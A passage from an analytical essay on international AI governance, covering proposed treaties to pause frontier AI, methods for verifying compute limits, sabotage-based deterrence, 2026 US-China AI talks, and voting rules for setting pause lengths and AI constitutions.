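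*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a stricter treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed safely, while people kept using today's AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach that training limit.

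A simpler treaty could cap the electricity that each country's AI data centres use.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty | Cap on data-centre power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | The capability of new models | The size of training runs, and research leading towards superintelligence | Total computing power, indirectly |
| **How the parties check** | Chip tracking, audited data centres and open research | Chip tracking, monitored clusters and checks on researchers | Electricity meters, satellite images and site visits |
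| **What follows a breach** | Each side can disable chips the other has added since the deal | Sanctions and, in an extreme case, sabotage or attacks on the hardware | The other country lifts its own cap |

The power cap is the easiest to check and the least precise. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. Together they could perform 10²⁴ calculations in about ten hours. A power cap low enough to prevent a training run of that size would also shut down most commercial AI.

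A higher cap would still slow the growth of computing power. If new chips do 40% more work per watt each year, computing power under a fixed cap doubles about every two years, instead of every six months as in Gan's example. Gan finds that this growth rate is one of the two inputs that most affect how long the agreement lasts. A power cap could therefore help a pause last longer, although the pause would have to be defined in some other way.

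Plan A depends on finding AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips from customer records and the power use of large data centres. Inspectors in the few factories that make AI chips would track new ones. A secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would do research at about 12% of full speed, according to Gan's square-root rule. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

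That estimate is the weakest point of the plan, because a better algorithm would help the hidden project as much as making it larger would. Plan A addresses this by making research transparent, so that each country would learn of the other's important advances. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes one benefit as learning which results are frightening and then stopping. But open research would also let a secret project learn what works.

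If either country broke the deal, Plan A would undo the growth in computing power since the deal began. An interview with its lead author, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the two could build the centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war. Undoing the growth would be faster than restarting research and would leave a cheat with much less to gain. But a government would have to trust its rival not to use the kill switches as a weapon during a crisis over Taiwan, or to threaten to use them in a trade dispute.

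Plan A would also let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no project had an overwhelming lead. That makes a dictatorship by one company or state less likely, but Gan finds that close rivals have less time to respond to cheating. The plan therefore needs better monitoring than a pause between unequal rivals would.

MIRI's draft faces a different difficulty because researchers can do dangerous work on a whiteboard or with a few chips. Inspectors can count chips, but to find forbidden research they would have to interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and examine what companies were working on. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, ending the American lead and creating some risk of authoritarian control.

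In both designs, the American government has more to give up. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. That makes China's participation constraint easier to meet and the American one harder. The United States would have to believe that a catastrophe was likely enough, or its lead fragile enough, for a tie to be better than continuing the race. Otherwise, China would have to offer something in return, such as a larger share of the gains.

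### Why earlier agreements failed

Agreements can break down even when the inspections work. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016, and the United States withdrew in 2018 although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Inspections under New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. In both cases a government decided it no longer wanted the agreement. Partly for this reason, Plan A aims to finish the work within a decade or two.

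The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen without verification. It banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. As with biological weapons, the same laboratories do both harmless and dangerous AI work, but AI also requires large numbers of specialised chips that only a few factories can make.

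### Counting chips and checking their work

Most verification proposals are based on this dependence on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, points out that large data centres are hard to hide, that governments can restrict access to chips, and that inspectors can measure computing power. None of this is true of algorithms or data, which people can copy for almost nothing.

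The simplest way to verify a pause needs no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras that would show if anyone removed them. They could compare the count with sales records. A country would then know where its rival's chips were, but not what they were being used for.

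Chips could report some of this themselves. In a location check, a chip would answer signals from known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a feature that records how chips are connected. Training a frontier model requires very fast links between thousands of chips, whereas answering customers' questions mostly doesn't, so the connections are evidence of what a cluster can do. But a feature built into an American chip would not reassure China, which might suspect a back door. Millions of older chips would also lack these features.

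Engineers have therefore looked for ways to check the work from outside the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The check would work as follows:

1. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The hash doesn't reveal the data themselves.
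2. Later, an auditor picks some of the fingerprints at random and demands the data behind them. The operator can't substitute other data, because the fingerprints wouldn't match.
3. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which examines or reruns the work to check that it was what the operator had declared.
4. The facility tells the auditor whether the work complied with the agreement and keeps everything else secret.

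The auditor needs few samples. If 1% of the work in a data centre breaks the rules, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including some of it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that reruns the work on computers with no outside connection and does not need a chip that both countries trust.

These verification systems aren't ready for a treaty. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A large data centre has thousands of racks, and its operator might be a government trying to cheat. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that the technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Both sources have a stake in the matter, since Amodo builds such systems and Alexander has recommended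 grants for organisations that do.

Even perfect taps only show what happens in the data centres that inspectors know about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford survey, lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges, since a country can't show an inspector that it has no undeclared sites. To look for such sites, its rival has to rely on satellites, electricity records, chip sales, spies and defectors. These sources are less precise than taps, but they are largely independent, and several weak methods together may be enough, as in the inspection game.

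### What inspection gives away

Inspectors who can tell whether a country is cheating may also learn its secrets. A visit to a data centre could reveal how a company trains its models, where a military project gets its computing power, or which cooling system an attacker should hit. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side often endangers the other.

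Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and other resources, and leaves out the secrets a country could lose by accepting inspectors. Suppose that loss lowers each country's payoff by 0.3, however much monitoring they do. The pause is then worth only 1.2 more than a race, so the countries would accept less monitoring, and the required window rises from 6.9 to 8.6 months. The agreement ends at month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the loss exceeds about 0.64, the agreement can't begin, because even the cheapest effective monitoring would leave the countries worse off than racing.

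One reason to prefer verification methods that give narrow answers is that they expose fewer secrets. A chip count reveals less than a visit by engineers who can open every server, and a hash reveals less than the data it was computed from. The same problem arose with nuclear warheads, for which scientists have developed "information barriers", devices that confirm an object is a warhead without showing its design. But narrow checks are easier to cheat, so a country that allows only a yes-or-no answer gives its rival less reason to trust the result. A credible agreement therefore requires some exposure.

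Inspections could harm the United States and China by different amounts, even if both accept the same visits. A country that is ahead in algorithms has more to lose if they are exposed, and one that fears an attack has more to lose from revealing where its chips are. The agreement fails if the harm is too great for either country to accept.

### Sabotage as the alternative

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and then, if necessary, with attacks on power supplies or data centres. Since each state would expect sabotage, none would try to gain dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argued that the great powers were already in roughly this position.

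In an inspection game, sabotage increases the loss from being caught. If it reduced the caught cheat's payoff in Gan's example from 1 to 0, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to 22%. The threat of sabotage also works against a state that has signed nothing, whereas Plan A and MIRI's treaty would each need some threat of their own to deter such a state.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND were among the critics who doubted the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack everybody can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack first, based on its own estimate of what a rival's computers are about to achieve.

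Suppose a state would lose 10 units of value if its rival's project succeeded, and would lose 3 on average by sabotaging it, because of the risk of war. If sabotage always works, the state should attack when it thinks the project has more than a 30% chance of success. At 30%, seven out of ten attacks would hit a project that was going to fail anyway. If sabotage works only half the time, the state should wait until the chance is above 60%, by which point it may be too late.

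A state's estimate of its rival's AI capabilities would be poor. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. If two rival states each believe they can disable the other's AI, both have reason to act quickly in a crisis.

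Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places and restart on other chips. It can also build its data centres underground or disconnect them from public networks. Each precaution makes the threat of sabotage less credible, and a rival may see it as preparation for a breakout.

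MAIM and verification therefore overlap. Inspectors would reduce false alarms, and some prospect of punishment would make their findings matter. Plan A's kill switches are a kind of sabotage that both sides accept in advance, with a known trigger and known limits. A threat agreed beforehand is safer than one that each side has to guess at, but only if the two governments can agree on what counts as a breach.

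### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments spent 2026 setting up ways to talk about AI. They have announced no limit on its development and no inspections.

When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two delegations were discussing AI guardrails. They planned a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). This was the easiest place to start, because neither government gains when a terrorist gets a model. Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of it.

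The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

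*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official statements on AI, which were nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". If one government thinks the channel covers only the most advanced systems and the other thinks it covers all AI, they will disagree about which incidents to report.

Bessent described the channel in November as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. The article cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin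 of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Such a hotline can help with accidents but not with cheating, because each government decides what to report. It would be more useful alongside inspections, because officials could ask for an explanation of anything suspicious that inspectors found before restarting a race or ordering an attack. In Gan's example, shortening the time between discovery and response by one month adds about four months to the agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

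Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They discussed superintelligence but gave no specific definition. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is broader than the 2024 statement by Xi and then-President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise came with a way to check it, and a rival can hardly observe whether a human made a decision or just approved a computer's recommendation.

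In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's appeal fits China's earlier positions. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for human control of AI and a larger role for the United Nations, and objected to countries using technology to keep others from developing AI. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, partly to widen access to the technology.

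These positions support cooperation on safety, but they aren't an offer to stop. They also link safety to chip access, while the United States treats the two as separate. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the American government tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and that the dispute continued afterwards. Export controls lengthen the American response window in Gan's model by slowing the follower. But they push China to make its own chips, which would be harder for American inspectors to trace, and give it a reason to see a pause as another way to hold it back.

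Verification research could move ahead while this dispute continues. The think tank IFP recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information. The two governments could, for example, let each other's inspectors count the chips in one commercial data centre and test network taps there. Neither would have to slow down for this, and both would learn how much inspection costs, which in Gan's model largely determines whether a pause can last.

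## Voting rules for decisions about AI development

Governments that agree to slow AI development together still have to decide how much to slow it, and they will probably disagree. Social choice theory divides this problem into whose preferences count, how much weight each gets, and which rule turns them into a decision. Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem show that no rule is perfect, but the choice of rule can determine the outcome.

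Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Suppose that the voters are delegates and the options are full speed, pacing and a pause:

| Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full speed | Pacing | Pause |
| 4 | Full speed | Pause | Pacing |
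| 9 | Pacing | Pause | Full speed |
| 4 | Pause | Full speed | Pacing |
| 2 | Pause | Pacing | Full speed |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners:

- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, which is the pause. Full speed then beats pacing by 12 votes to 11.
- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. The pause wins with 25 points, against 24 for pacing and 20 for full speed.
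- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer full speed to pacing (12 to 11), pacing to a pause (13 to 10) and a pause to full speed (15 to 8). The rule breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, so pacing wins.

Delegates would do better to choose the voting rule before they know each other's rankings of the policy options. Otherwise, they would fight over the rule as hard as over the policy.

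### The length of a pause

Choosing the length of a pause is easier, because the options can be ordered from shortest to longest. Suppose five governments want pauses of 0, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The mean is 9 months and the median, the middle value, is 6.

If the pause length is set by the mean report, the government that wants 24 months has a reason to exaggerate. Reporting 60 raises the mean to 16.2, and reporting 99 raises it to 24. If the length is set by the median report, reporting 60 changes nothing, because the middle value is still 6. That government can move the median only by reporting less than 6, which would shorten the pause.

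The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that choosing the median vote gives nobody a reason to lie when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. Moulin also found the other rules with this property that treat all voters alike and use only their favourites. Each takes the median of the real votes and some "phantom" votes that the designer fixes in advance.

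For example, if all four phantom votes are set at zero, the five governments get the shortest pause that any of them wants, which is the rule the AI mediator used earlier. If three are set at zero and one at the longest length allowed, the governments get the second shortest pause, 3 months. A treaty can therefore favour shorter or longer pauses without giving governments a reason to lie about the length they want.

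Taking the median encourages honest voting, but it doesn't account for how strongly each government feels. A government that wants 24 months because it expects a catastrophe has no more influence than one with a mild preference for 12.

### Packages and walkouts

The median loses its advantage when governments have to settle several connected questions. Suppose governments A, B and C vote separately on the length of a pause and on whether to have inspections. A wants 12 months with inspections, but prefers no pause to a pause without inspections. B wants 12 months without inspections. C wants neither a pause nor inspections.

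If all three governments vote honestly, the median length is 12 months and the majority rejects inspections, which is the worst result for A. If A votes for zero months instead, the median falls to zero, which A prefers. Voting on each question separately encourages honesty only if a government's view on one question doesn't depend on the answer to the other.

Voting on whole packages doesn't solve the problem. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when packages differ in two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can usually end at almost any package, so whoever sets the order of the votes can steer the result.

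Moulin's theorem also assumes that everyone stays. Suppose each of the five governments dislikes a pause that is some number of months too long exactly as much as one that is equally too short. It will then leave rather than accept a pause more than twice as long as it wants. At 6 months, the government that wants no pause leaves. The median of the other four is halfway between 6 and 12, or 9 months, so the government that wants 3 leaves too. The remaining three have a median of 12 months, the most that the government that wants 6 will accept. The pause is now longer, but it no longer includes the two governments most eager to continue development.

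Once the first government has left, taking the shortest length instead of the median would keep the other four together at 3 months, but it would let the most reluctant member decide. The threat of a walkout may also lead a government that wants to keep a reluctant partner to vote for a shorter pause than it prefers, so even the median no longer guarantees honest votes.

### Weighted votes in a joint project

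A powerful country is less likely to leave if it has more votes. *lit review of some international organisations* traces weighted voting from commodity organisations after the First World War to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. But a country's influence isn't proportional to its share of the votes. In the example, if the government that wants no pause held 52% of the votes, the weighted median would be zero whatever the other four wanted.

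Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines a possible compromise: Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Each member's vote depended on how much it used the system, with the United States starting at 60.1% and guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but couldn't block them forever. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

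Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project unless the project approved it. The plan divides ownership, and with it the votes, as follows:

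| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the project's rules on training and aggression | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over relatively few decisions.

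Companies and individuals can buy shares but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough votes for a major decision. Only the second condition, that six of the nine founders agree, would then restrain it. That condition appears in the main proposal but not in the draft treaty attached to it, so another government that signed the treaty as drafted might have no real say.

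Even with both conditions, the allies would have limited control over the pace of AI development. The draft treaty requires a supermajority to adopt a policy on scaling up AI safely. But its list of major decisions doesn't include starting the next training run or pausing between runs, so the United States could decide these alone wherever the policy didn't settle them. The project might also speed AI up at first, because it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. Forethought accepts this in exchange for a bigger lead, which would let the project slow down later.

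The plan backs the votes with physical controls. If the technology allows, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If any one leader could use a switch alone, that leader's country would have a veto it lacks under the voting rule.

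Intelsat also shows how voting shares change when power does. Its first agreement was temporary, and the one that replaced it in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. The allies had accepted poor terms at first partly because everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. An intelligence explosion could make the lead grow instead, which would make a promise to renegotiate later worth much less. The proposed AI treaty postpones permanent arrangements until as late as five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that comes first.

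### A convention that starts at a threshold

A plan by the philosopher William MacAskill, which Forethought published in January 2026, specifies when international talks would start but leaves most of the rules for later. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month once AI reached a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. During that month, it would host a convention on limits to AI, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and other matters that few existing rules cover. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal AI models.

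Waiting until then would give the delegates better evidence and better AI systems to advise them. A fixed event would also give politicians something to prepare for. The United States should be able to pause without losing its lead if it is well over a month ahead. But MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, so the other countries would mostly be advisers.

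Forethought had earlier suggested a more equal convention of 1,000 people, drawn from countries in proportion to population. They would use approval voting, in which each person votes for every option they find acceptable and the option with the most votes wins. The United States would have about 42 seats and China about 170. An American government that expects to win the race seems unlikely to accept this, and the first round alone would last a year.

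Under MacAskill's plan, a panel of leading experts would decide when AI has reached the threshold, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data as guidelines. The plan doesn't specify who appoints the panel or how many members must agree. These choices matter because the leading country would prefer a late declaration, which postpones its pause, and countries that are behind would prefer an early one, while the leader still needs their cooperation.

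Suppose the panel has nine members, and each judges correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others:

| Votes needed to declare the threshold | Chance of a declaration if AI has reached it | Chance of a false alarm if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 99.6% | 54% |
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |

A missed threshold could defeat the purpose of the convention, while a false alarm would waste a month. That favours a low bar, but the United States would be committing to only one pause, and a false alarm would use it up. A simple majority looks like a reasonable compromise if the panel meets once. If it met every month, a 10% risk of a false alarm at each meeting would grow to about 72% over a year, assuming the errors were independent.

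The experts' errors probably wouldn't be independent, because all nine would rely on data from the same few companies. If those data were misleading, nine experts might do no better than one. The evidence could also be too imprecise for any panel to settle the question. METR's October estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so honest experts would have disagreed about whether it met a threshold of "twice as fast".

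Several governments could appoint the panel's members long before a declaration seemed likely, and the evaluators now working inside AI companies could supply the data. Each expert could estimate the speed-up, and the panel could use the median so that one biased member couldn't move the result far. Congress would also have to make the pause start automatically. Otherwise, the president could dispute the panel's finding just when the leader in AI development had most to gain from continuing.

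### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have tested collective decisions on a narrower question, which values a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked American adults in 2023 to write rules for a chatbot. The 1,002 participants were representative of the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but all had recently read about or discussed generative AI.

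1. Participants voted on 21 starting statements and on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't put into effect, which left 275 statements.
3. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar opinions. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it.
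4. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution for Claude.
5. They trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and compared the two.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule weakens that objection. Suppose 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement, and the first group is nearly twice as large. About three quarters of all participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.38, far below the required 0.723. But the rule protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five.

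A rule that rewards consensus also leaves the hardest disagreements unsettled. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes two opposing statements that failed because neither had enough support in both groups. One would have put the common good above individual rights, and the other would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution therefore took no position on the conflict.

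The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The models trained on them did equally well on language and math tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. But the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and they trained both on the same questions, some of which had little to do with the public's principles.

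Anthropic made limited use of the result. Its report *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) says that the company added one principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution, telling the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that it makes no reference to the public experiment and argues that transparency is no substitute for democratic authorisation. Abiri overlooks the principle added in 2024, but one principle is little to adopt from an experiment that the company itself considered a success. Lawfare considers it an open question whether outside reviewers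 will have any authority to amend the new document.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. One of them, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans which values a chatbot should draw on when advising on divisive subjects such as abortion, and which of two values was wiser. About 89% felt the process represented them well. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team to build public input into its models.

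OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. That is more than most consultations achieve, but OpenAI still chose which objections to accept. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

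Citizens' assemblies give participants more time to learn and argue. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends and took their advice on the European Union's agenda for AI. Meta's forum in late 2023 was larger, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users know about it. Neither assembly could bind a government or a company.

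### Training as an election

Developers combine people's judgements even when they don't hold a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, software learns a score that predicts their choices, and the model learns to give answers that score highly. When people disagree, the software combines their choices into one score using a rule that perhaps nobody chose deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on questions of fact and more widely accepted.

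*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the score, the most common method implicitly ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. An answer ranks high if people would usually prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours bland answers that most people can accept over distinctive ones that divide them.

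Adding a near-copy of an existing option can also change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose 60 delegates prefer pacing to a pause and 40 prefer a pause, so pacing wins. Then someone proposes a second pause that is almost identical to the first but that everyone likes slightly less. Pacing gets two points from each of the 60 delegates who rank it first, for a total of 120. The original pause gets one point from each of those delegates, who rank it second, and two from each of the other 40, so it wins with 140. A language model can generate many versions of the same answer, and a delegation could do the same with treaty proposals.

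Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking several people to rank the same answers and combining their rankings with a voting rule chosen for the purpose. Developers could also train software to predict how different people would judge an answer, then let a representative sample of simulated voters decide. This would be cheaper, but the language models in the earlier race experiment varied much less than the people they stood in for, so simulated voters might miss real disagreements.

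The median is useful here too. If an evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, the first can lower the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but can't change the median.

### Why agreed values don't settle the pace

A constitution tells a model how to behave, but the company decides how much computing power to buy and when to start the next training run. The company could give its model values that everyone accepts and start training a more powerful model the next day. A constitution could tell a model to refuse to do AI research, but it might not bind all of the company's models. Abiri points out that Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

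Communities can also accept differences in their AIs' values more easily than differences in how fast they develop AI. Conitzer and colleagues compare an AI's users to a group choosing a restaurant, who can split up if they disagree. One community could use a model that stresses individual liberty and another a model that stresses the common good, though the two systems might come into conflict. But if one community lets its developers race, it exposes the others to the risk of a catastrophe too.

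Anthropic asked the public what rules a chatbot should follow, and OpenAI asked how its models should behave. Lawmakers could use similar methods to ask how fast AI development should proceed. California's SB 27, for example, leaves the length of its waiting period blank. A randomly chosen panel could hear from developers and their critics, then each member would name a number of days, and the panel would recommend the median. Lawmakers should set the bill's compute cap before the panel considers the waiting period, because the wait people want probably depends on how tight the cap is.
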